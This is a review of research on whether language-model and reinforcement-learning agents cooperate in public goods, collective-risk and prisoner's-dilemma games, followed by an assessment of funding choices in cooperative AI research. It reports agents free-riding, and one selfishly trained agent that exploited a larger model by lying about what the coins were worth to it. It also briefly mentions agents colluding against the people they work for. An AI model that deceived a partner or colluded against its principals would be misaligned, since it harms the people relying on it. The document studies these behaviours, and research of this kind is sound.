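Each of N players receives e tokens and contributes cᵢ of them to the pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by α and divides it equally, so player i ends the round with

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N

Each contributed token returns α tokens to the group but only α/N to the player who gave it. If α is greater than 1 and less than N, the group gains from every contribution and the contributor loses.

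Suppose seven players have 20 tokens each and α is 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps its tokens while the other six contribute all of theirs, each player receives 27.4 tokens from the pot, so the free-rider ends with 47.4 and the others with 27.4.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) used these values and gave agents a way to respond to free-riders. At the start of each of 15 rounds, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then played the game with the other members. Each agent also had 20 extra tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on one another. Each token spent either rewarded the recipient with one token or punished it by taking away three.

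In the example above, if each of the six contributors spent one token on punishing the free-rider, it would lose 18 tokens and end with 29.4, less than the 32 it could have had by cooperating. But each contributor would prefer the others to pay for the punishment, so punishing is itself a public good.

### Models that reason at length

The experiment compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of the same model played together. They could not talk, and their identification numbers changed every round, so an agent couldn't retaliate against a particular player.

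| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer | Choices of the sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
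| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

All four ordinary models reached and maintained a high level of cooperation. The o1-mini agents gave less and less, and left the sanctioning group. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini gave about the same amount whatever happened. At high effort, o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview.

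People in the laboratory study that inspired the experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. That loss probably explains why o3-mini at high effort earned only 37 tokens per round, including unspent sanctioning tokens. Its agents would have had 40 each if nobody had contributed or punished.

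### Whether reasoning was the cause

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to strategies that are rational for the individual but bad for the group. They had GPT-4o sort the reasons that agents gave for their contributions. Cooperative arguments appeared in 91.5% of the reasons from the increasingly cooperative models, compared with 28.1% of those from the increasingly defecting type. But o1-mini was the only model of the second type, and an agent that contributes nothing will naturally offer reasons for doing so, so the stated reasons add little to what the contributions already show.

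The reasoning models also differ from the ordinary ones in other ways, such as their training data. The study's best comparison is therefore between o3-mini's three levels of effort, where the average contribution rose with more reasoning. This is weak evidence against the proposed explanation, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's.

*CoopEval* (2026) also complicates the explanation. It tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. The newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length. Gemini 3 Flash did so with its reasoning either on or off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it still free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions.

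Models can therefore free-ride without long reasoning. The researchers speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models. A simpler explanation may be the prompts, which told every model to maximize its own points in *CoopEval* but stated no goal in the 2025 study. If that instruction alone makes nearly every model defect, reasoning could hardly increase defection. A better test, which neither study ran, would have one current model play the 2025 game without a stated goal, both with and without reasoning.

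### Paying when nothing is at stake

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, directly measured the effect of a stated goal using a collective-risk game, in which a group must raise enough money to prevent a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, so an equal share is 20 per player. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

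At p = 0.1, players who all give nothing keep 36 units each on average, while players who all give an equal share of the target keep 20. At p = 0.9, giving nothing leaves them with 4 on average, so reaching the target is much better. The two options are equally good at p = 0.5.

The researchers tested five models from different companies across 3,950 games. When six copies of a model played together, four models gave close to 20 units at every risk above zero. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time at p = 0.9 and never at p = 0.1. Extreme caution could explain the models' contributions at low risk, but not at zero risk, where a contribution protects nobody. The table shows the average amount each agent gave at zero risk under three prompts.

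| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group must reach the target. Removing such language changed little. Telling the agent that only its own final payoff mattered made a large difference to three of the four models that had been contributing. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk (7.7 units) and an equal share at high risk (20.1). Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units at both levels.

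The models' answers to direct questions did not always match their play. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether giving an equal share and reaching the target would earn more on average than giving nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but the amounts they gave in the game hardly changed.

The agents did respond to one another, so the paper's title is a little too strong. When Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted partners who always gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in what four of the models gave. Risk explained at most 5%, although it would have explained half of the variation for an agent that always made the best reply. Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing once the target was out of reach. With partners who gave nothing,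 Qwen still gave 12.1 units per game after that point, and Grok gave 11.1. Some of these contributions may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

Giving exactly an equal share is also a weakness in mixed groups, because it leaves no margin for a partner who stops contributing. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave two units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth.

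### Larger groups and larger populations

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups by having models write programs to play for them. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then turned them into code. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that put the group first and half for a selfish one. This produced 9,216 programs for three 20-round games: a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. The models make no decisions during play, so a group can have up to 256 members.

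The programs can react to how many other players cooperated in earlier rounds, but not to which ones. The researchers ran each program against every possible sequence of moves in a short four-player game. In the public goods game, the group-minded programs from Claude and GPT roughly followed a rule of cooperating when at least one other player had cooperated in the previous round. Gemini's were closer to a rule that required all three others to have cooperated.

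Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows the population's total reward after 2,000 rounds of copying, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

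In small groups, a few cooperators can end up together by chance and do so well that others copy them. This is much less likely in a group of 64. But in the public goods game, part of the decline comes from the payoffs. The multiplier was 2 for every group size, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. A multiplier of 32 for groups of 64 would have kept the individual return the same and shown the effect of size alone.

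Huynh and colleagues also simulated copying, but varied the population size while keeping six players in each game. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen, because the player who gives least in a game earns most in it. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% when the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30, agents also competed with players from other games, and Gemini's equal shares did best at moderate and high risk. A larger population can therefore help cooperation, even if having more players in each game harms it.

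### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* mainly set out to compare the four mechanisms mentioned earlier: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. In repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The paper tested two kinds of reputation record, one showing only a player's own past games and one also showing how earlier partners had behaved. Players knew a mediator's plan, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect", before delegating to it.

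A contract can remove the incentive to free-ride in the three-player public goods game. Each player has one unit and α is 1.5, so a player gains half a unit by keeping it rather than contributing it. If the contract makes anyone who keeps their unit pay 0.3 to each of the other two, a free-rider gains 0.5 but pays 0.6, so contributing is the better choice whatever the others do.

The researchers had the models propose and vote on mediators and contracts, then tested every combination of models. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The public goods scores are calculated from the average payoffs. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became a larger share of the population.

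| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods only | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | 0.17 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.10 | Not calculated |
| None | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

This ranking is only moderately stable. It matches the order of individual earnings for four of the six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned most with mediation and less with contracts than with repetition, apparently because it was sometimes too generous to defectors. Of the five mechanisms, GPT-4o did best with repetition and worst with mediation. The order also changes in the trust game, where repetition came first and contracts third. After selection, the differences between contracts, mediation and repetition almost disappear, so much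 of the original gap came from weaker models that used the mechanisms badly.

The low score for reputation contrasts with the results from Clean Up, where people cooperated when they could identify one another, as did learning agents designed to use reputations. The language models had the necessary information, but a longer record made them cooperate less. They may have had trouble using the information, or a few defectors may have been enough to damage everyone's record.

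### Separating the possible causes

A reinforcement-learning agent that free-rides has learned to do so from reward. A language model might do it because it calculates that free-riding will give it a higher payoff, because it follows patterns in its training text, or because it follows instructions to put itself first. These causes lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Evidence |
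|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Contributions follow the payoffs | Mixed: risk had little effect in the study by Huynh and colleagues, but models in *CoopEval* cooperated more when a mechanism made it pay |
| Patterns in text | Familiar behaviour persists when the payoffs no longer support it | Some support: four of five models paid at zero risk |
| Instructions | A new goal changes behaviour under the same payoffs | Strong: stating a selfish goal sharply reduced zero-risk payments for three of those four models |

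Models might also pay at zero risk because later training rewarded them for being helpful. This test can't distinguish that explanation from imitation of text, and Huynh and colleagues present both only as hypotheses.

A useful further test would raise α above N, so that each contributed token returns more than one token to the player who gave it. A selfish agent that calculates its payoff should then contribute everything, and a reinforcement learner should learn to do the same. A model that has only learned the usual account of public goods games would continue to free-ride. None of these studies reports such a test. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied α from 1.2 to 2.5, which is too low to reverse the incentive in any group of three or more. Llama-3.3-70B gave between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens at every value, so it seems to have given a habitual amount rather than calculated its payoff.

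Reinforcement-learning agents trained on their own reward tend to free-ride. On present evidence, this finding carries over to language models mainly when the prompt gives them a selfish goal, which is the closest equivalent to that training. Recent models with such a goal usually free-ride in a one-shot game. Without a selfish goal, many contribute even when they have nothing to gain, which agents trained on their own reward would have no reason to keep doing.

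### Whether text games are too simple

Naming a number is a much simpler task than cleaning a river, where agents also have to find the dirt and divide the labour. Models' training data also probably includes a great deal about the standard games. *CoopEval* suggests that this may be one reason the models it tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the prompts hid the names of the game and its actions.

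The objection is strongest against the one-shot games. The other three studies used games of 10 to 20 rounds, in which agents could react to what others had done. Willis and colleagues also defend simple games because such games separate a model's strategy from its ability to handle a complicated environment. The old Clean Up results often didn't separate the two. In a simple game, researchers can also calculate exactly when a contribution is wasted.

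Text games are therefore useful for finding out why a model free-rides, but they are a poor guide to how much it would clean in Clean Up. Several models in OpenCleanup also left more of the work to others as the trials went on, so the results from the two kinds of game match at least partly. A closer comparison would give the same model the same stated goal in both. If it contributed tokens in the text game but neglected the river, it would probably be having difficulty with the simulated world, such as failing to see what its cleaning achieved.

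## Training language models with reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

Telling a language model to maximize its own payoff is only roughly equivalent to training an agent on its own reward. Developers already use reinforcement learning to make language models follow instructions and reason at length, so the language-model agents in the previous sections were partly trained this way. But that training usually treats other agents as a fixed part of the task. Since 2024, several teams have trained language models on the payoffs of social dilemmas, often with a partner that was learning at the same time.

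### From payoffs to weights

The prompt contains the game's rules and earlier moves, and the model's reply is its action. The game's payoff is the reward. After each batch of games, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define its network, to make replies that earned a higher reward than usual more likely. Unlike prompting, training changes the weights, so the learned behavior can persist even when the prompt doesn't mention the games.

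Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so these teams mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes gives. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, the model that almost always fired its cleaning beam in Clean Up was trained on the same basic actions. It then fired the beam even more often, 98.4% of the time, and still earned nothing. The researchers next offered a menu of larger actions, such as cleaning the dirt at a particular spot, and had a program work out the steps. With this menu, seven agents with separate added weights learned to collect about 93 apples per 150-step episode. When all seven shared one set of added weights, they collected 0.1 apples per episode, apparently because one set couldn't support both cleaners and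 eaters.

The reward in this study was the team's total, so no agent could gain by free-riding. Even so, a high reward didn't always mean the agents were cooperating. In an Overcooked kitchen where either cook could make soup alone, one agent learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle.

### Training on selfish rewards

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using their own payoffs as the reward. Each model played against a copy of itself in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

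One game was a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The prompt labelled the actions A and B to make the game harder to recognise. All four models' average payoffs started above 1 and gradually fell towards 1 during training.

In another game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, scoring 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the average is 50. The winning hand changes between rounds, so both players do better in the long run if whoever has the losing hand asks for no coins. The trained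 agents told the truth about their hands, then asked for all the coins anyway. They also learned to be greedy in the third game, Split No-Comm, where players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two separately trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, also ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated stag hunt, nine of ten runs ended with both players hunting hare, although both would have earned more by hunting stag together.

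The central finding about selfish trained agents therefore also holds for small language models. The drift away from cooperation is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma. In the splitting games, the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so they may not have been cooperative to begin with.

The learning rule may also be part of the cause. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes small networks, not language models, in the shared-orchard game that Perolat and colleagues used in 2017. Agents trained with deep Q-learning overharvested at first and later recovered, as in the original experiment, but agents trained with PPO stayed greedy even after prolonged training. Garcia Segura and colleagues used PPO, and Piche and colleagues used GRPO, a related method. Their results might differ with another learning rule, though PPO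 and GRPO are common choices for training language models.

### How Advantage Alignment works

Piche and colleagues then tried a remedy from opponent shaping, the line of work that LOLA began. LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced a method that needs less computation and proved that LOLA and LOQA implicitly do the same thing.

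An advantage measures how much better a game went than usual after a particular move. Training in the language-model version works as follows:

1. Start K games from the same random seed, so that chance events such as the players' hands are the same in each.
2. For every round, add up the payoffs each player receives from that round on, counting later payoffs less.
3. Subtract the average of the same total in the other K − 1 games. This gives the agent's advantage aₜ and its partner's advantage bₜ in round t.
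4. Calculate the agent's credit for the round:

   cₜ = aₜ + βγ × bₜ × (γaₜ₋₁ + γ²aₜ₋₂ + …)

5. Adjust the weights to increase the average over games of Σₜ cₜ log π(yₜ), where π(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the text yₜ it wrote in round t.

Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. With β = 0, the credit is just the agent's own advantage, as in ordinary selfish training. The full objective also has terms that help keep training stable.

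The bracket is positive if recent rounds went well for the agent and negative if they went badly. Suppose that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and that a cooperative move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was 2, and there were no earlier rounds, its credit is

−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.43

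Training then makes cooperation more likely, even though the move's own advantage is negative. If the previous advantage was −2, the credit is −3.43 and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help its partner after good rounds and stop after bad ones, much like tit-for-tat.

The program needs both players' rewards only during training. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to groups by adding a separate term for each other player.

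### Whether the remedy restored cooperation

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B eight times in each game. In about half of the training games, the model played with an older version of itself. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Trained on | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
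| The sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of both payoffs did best with their own kind but badly against greedy partners, like many of Melting Pot's prosocial agents. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less with their own kind but were harder to exploit. They weren't entirely fair to the agents trained on the sum, though, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1.

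The average of 41.6 also includes two failed runs, which ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents playing copies of themselves averaged 2.96, close to the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat also worked there, but it didn't produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

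So far, the evidence for this remedy comes from one model family. With the same prompt and settings, all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

The researchers also trained a selfish Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes claimed that the coins were worth more to it because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort, accepted this. By contrast, a selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent ended up cooperating with it.

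### Shaping a partner while it learns

Garcia Segura and colleagues used a different opponent-shaping method, ShapeLLM. An ordinary learner updates its weights after every 20-round game, while the "shaper" updates only after five such games. The shaper's total reward therefore includes what it gains from changes in its partner's behaviour. The shaper also receives a count of earlier outcomes. However, giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current game did not produce the same effect.

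In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, less than the 1 each would get from mutual defection. The shaper cooperated at first, then gradually defected more while its partner kept cooperating. With the ordinary stag hunt payoffs, the shaper led both players to hunt stag, and each earned 3.96. To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to change the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The partner then earned 2.86. Whether the shaper's influence helps its partner therefore depends on what the shaper gains.

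In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a simpler way to get agents to cooperate, although their agents were small recurrent networks, not language models. Each agent played half of its 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against another learner and half against randomly generated strategies that reacted only to the previous round. It had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves. The learners came to cooperate with one another, but they defected if the researchers removed the random strategies or told them which kind of partner they had.

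Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. Agents trained on the random strategies learned to adapt during a game. A new agent could then exploit one of these adaptable agents by pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two such exploiters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. But with one of the two learning methods, some pairs later returned to defecting.

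Weis and colleagues think training with a mixture of partners could scale to language models, which also adapt to text they have just read. Results from Piche and colleagues give some reason for caution, because without the Advantage Alignment term their agents became greedy even when they trained against older versions of themselves. But those older versions were probably much less varied than random strategies, so the two findings don't conflict. Training a language model with Weis and colleagues' mixture would directly test whether the approach scales.

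### Other games and other partners

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for moral behaviour. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone, and deontology, which judges them by rules. Some of the resulting strategies carried over to other games with two players and two choices. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and the test games were similar to the training game. A model could do well in the test games through a habit such as choosing the cooperative option, without any broader concern for others.

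*Pedagogical Games* describes a harder test, in which models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games were placed in unrelated interactive environments. The training reduced harmful actions there by up to 35% when it used repeated public goods games, but not when it used two-player games of reciprocity. The reduction also depended on matching the difficulty of the environment to the model's ability. The 35% figure is a best case, but the result suggests that the choice of training game matters, and that the repeated prisoner's dilemma may be a poor one if the aim is broad cooperation.

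Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game and tested them only in that game, so their results don't show whether an agent that learned to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma would also do so in Trust-and-Split. They did test agents with unfamiliar partners, including unconditional cooperators and greedy agents. But when they paired two Advantage Alignment agents, both came from the same training run. Agents from different runs might have learned different ways to signal a return to cooperation after a defection, just as Hanabi agents trained together can develop conventions that other partners don't share.

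### Larger models

The selfish language models in these experiments had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models such as GPT-OSS-120B appeared only as fixed partners. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o for a prisoner's dilemma, but the model learned from examples of calculated best choices, not from rewards. None of this shows whether a current frontier model would come to defect under selfish training. Such a model might start with a stronger tendency to cooperate, or it might more quickly find profitable ways to exploit a partner.

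The number of players is another gap. Piche and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only pairs, and the language models trained on Clean Up shared a team reward. To match the original experiments most closely, researchers would train several language models on Clean Up, reward each only for its own apples, and then test them with unfamiliar players. Advantage Alignment has been tested in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, but with small networks.

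Cost is an obstacle for academic groups. One Trust-and-Split run with a small model took about 48 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Training a selfish agent against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, took about 56 hours and $300 in fees, so Piche and colleagues did it only once. The agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano too, but one run is too few to estimate how often that would happen.

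## Judging the decision to rely on trained agents in games

No single organisation decided that research on cooperative AI should rely on small trained agents. DeepMind employed the researchers who built Melting Pot and paid for their computers. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which its founders announced in 2021 with a $15 million commitment, later supported some of this work with grants.

Judging the choice fairly means answering three separate questions: was it reasonable given what people knew in 2020, did it produce lasting knowledge, and would the same effort have achieved more elsewhere? The answers can differ, because a reasonable choice can turn out badly if a new technology overtakes it, and useful research can still achieve less than other work would have. It is also early to judge, because the Cooperative AI Foundation aims for improvements over 10 to 20 years or longer that would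 have been unlikely without its support, and Melting Pot was only five years old in 2026.

### What the people involved have said

There doesn't seem to be a formal retrospective. No post title on the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog up to September 2026 mentions one, and the closest statements are about narrower topics.

Trivedi and colleagues regretted how they had scored the 2023 contest but called the contest valuable. They also wrote that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem", with plenty of room for better scores in most scenarios, which suggests they had not given up on the suite. The co-authors included Lewis Hammond, now the foundation's research director, and Jakob Foerster, one of its advisers.

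The open self-criticism in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (December 2024) is about how the foundation ran its grants. Most of the proposals it received that year were out of scope, and it awarded less than half of its grant budget. Three months later, Tilli (2025) wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the projects it had funded were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term impact.

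The Cooperative AI Foundation did state a change of priority. It said the main goal of the 2024 Concordia contest was to build a community of researchers working on cooperation among language models. Stating a new priority does not imply that the earlier one was a mistake.

The 2026 funding call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners is more critical. It rules out "toy systems", defined as proposals that "do not engage with frontier-model agents under realistic deployment conditions". But the funders also say that stylised games and simulated social worlds have led to important progress, and the three examples they cite are all studies of language models. They object to simple settings, whatever kind of agent is in them, so a study in which language models only name a number could also be out of scope unless the applicants had a credible way to extend its results.

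The restriction is also recent. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation deliberately kept its scope as wide as possible. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025* lists the foundation's eight research areas for that year, none of which mentions a particular kind of agent. Five organisations issued the 2026 call together, so the call isn't the foundation's judgement on its own earlier grants.

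The remaining evidence is that some researchers took up new topics, which doesn't mean they changed their minds about their earlier work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* reports that Edward Hughes, who led the 2018 work on guilt and envy, mentored a project on cultural evolution among language-model agents. Natasha Jaques, who led the work on influence rewards, shared a $450,000 grant with Sergey Levine to study cooperation and negotiation in language models. Joel Leibo helped to build Concordia, but he also worked on *SocialJax* and was still analysing the Melting Pot contest with Tešić and colleagues in September 2025.

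### Whether the choice was reasonable in 2020

Experiments on cooperation needed agents that could act, and by 2020 reinforcement learning had produced the most impressive ones. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to draw on fields such as game theory and natural-language processing as well as reinforcement learning.

One of their two main examples was the self-driving car. Such a car should understand a police officer's wave and be able to tell other cars why it is waiting in a car park. In heavy traffic, it might let another car cross its lane if that car can commit to moving on. Trained agents were a sensible way to study driving, but this example also requires communication and commitment, two of the four capabilities in the agenda, and the first Melting Pot suite left out language. By the agenda's standard, the games were a reasonable place to begin but covered only part of the subject.

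### Arguments for the choice

One argument for relying on trained agents is that the methods, measures and trained researchers outlast the agents. The argument holds only if the ideas were not tied to reinforcement learning and later researchers would otherwise have had to develop them again. Good evidence shows that researchers reused the ideas. Smith and colleagues describe the Concordia contest as following in Melting Pot's tradition, and they kept its separation of substrate and background population. Researchers also moved to new work. For example, Akbir Khan, who received a £10,000 grant for work on opponent shaping and co-wrote the Melting Pot contest report, now works at Anthropic.

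The best reply is that many of these ideas didn't require trained networks. Axelrod's tournament, Schelling diagrams and the Gini coefficient are decades older than Melting Pot. This reply is weaker for opponent shaping, which began with learning agents and has since helped pairs of small language models cooperate. Many of the people who reused Melting Pot's test had also designed it, so their reuse is weak evidence of its value to others.

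A stronger argument for using trained agents is that experimenters can control the causes of their behavior. An experimenter can separately change a trained agent's rewards, learning rule and environment, but can't change the text that a prompted language model was trained on.

This control is useful today only if rewards affect language models in a similar way. Otherwise, a clear explanation of a small network applies only to that network. The evidence is mixed. Similar behaviour often had different causes in the two kinds of agent, but small language models did become greedy when trained on selfish rewards.

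The Cooperative AI Foundation has since funded research that combines the influences of training text and reward. Mia Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is studying goals that depend on how others fare, such as spite. She is investigating whether a model is more likely to acquire such a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with it. An agent trained without any text would be a useful comparison because it would show the effect of the reward alone.

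### Arguments against it

Critics of toy worlds assume that tools, memory, money and communication change how agents cooperate, so results from a world without them may not hold elsewhere. The 2026 funders want testbeds that include these features, and they want researchers to establish the real conditions under which a simulation's conclusions can be trusted. For Clean Up, that would mean showing which groups of deployed agents behave like the seven agents in the game.

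Supporters of simple games can reply that realistic simulations quickly become outdated. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, work is less likely to stay relevant if it depends heavily on properties of existing systems that will probably change. A realistic simulation of 2026 agents has this weakness, while the inequalities that define a social dilemma apply to any agent. But the foundation also warns against theory with very restrictive assumptions. The reply also defends simple dilemmas better than it defends many of the results, because much of what researchers measured in the games depended on the systems of the time. For example, the ranking of three learning methods changed between the two versions of Melting Pot.

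Another objection is that researchers often produced cooperation by changing the agents' rewards, whereas the difficult problem is cooperation between parties that keep their own interests. Knowing which rewards make a system cooperative does help developers, who choose the rewards for every system they train this way. But no company sets the rewards of its competitors' agents, and guilt works only if most of the group has it. The 2026 funders exclude solutions that need one party to control all the agents.

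This objection mostly doesn't apply to LOLA, a method in which an agent anticipates its partner's learning, though the original tests involved only pairs of agents. The funders also exclude work on making individual agents cooperative if it evaluates only the individual agents.

The lack of language matters because deployed agents will probably do much of their cooperating through messages. Supporters can reply that actions matter too, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their text-only contest left out non-verbal cues. This is a good reason to have both kinds of test, but it doesn't justify leaving language out of the first suite.

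Treating more cooperation as better is also a problem. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, groups fail because their members cooperate too little, but deployed agents could also cooperate too much, for example by colluding against the people they work for. In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it wanted to "control" cooperation between AI systems rather than "encourage" it, because cooperation is sometimes undesirable. Dafoe and colleagues had already discussed collusion in 2020, and researchers can study it with trained agents. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* lists a past project on detecting collusion in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The objection therefore applies more to the choice of games than to the choice of agents.

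### Whether language-model agents were foreseeable

The claim that researchers should have seen language-model agents coming implies that they should have predicted three developments. Language models would keep improving, would become able to choose actions over many steps, and would do this well enough to replace trained agents in experiments on cooperation.

By mid-2020 there was good evidence for the first prediction. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that larger models did better and could perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Dafoe and colleagues wrote their first draft in August 2019, before GPT-3 existed, but they knew about the model when they published. The people setting up the foundation could have asked an expert, since the prospective trustees in 2021 included Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, but this doesn't show that any expert predicted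 what followed.

Most of the evidence that language models could act came later. During 2022, several teams used them to plan robots' actions or operate websites. That November, researchers at Meta published a program that played Diplomacy at a human level, including the negotiations. This was a clear sign that language was becoming usable in games of cooperation and conflict. But the program combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning, so a careful reader could have concluded that trained agents needed language, not that language models would replace them.

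The criticism is therefore weak for 2020 and 2021, when DeepMind was building Melting Pot, and stronger for the contest in autumn 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. By then, the Cooperative AI Foundation was no longer relying on trained agents alone. According to its list of grants, its support for Jaques and Levine's language-model project began in the same year as its grant for the Melting Pot contest. The language-model grant was $450,000, compared with $134,175 for the contest.

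With little extra work, Melting Pot could have included a written description of what each player sees, which would have let researchers test language models on its games from the start. Mosquera and colleagues wrote a program that does this in 2024. The early models would have played badly, but researchers would have had several years of results for language models and trained agents in the same games.

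The general risk was also known at the time. In an early call for seminar proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asked whether the insights would "continue to be relevant as AI systems become increasingly powerful". Most people recognise warning signs more easily once they know the outcome. A firmer verdict would therefore need predictions about language-model agents that researchers wrote down between 2020 and 2022, including those that proved wrong.

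### What else the effort could have bought

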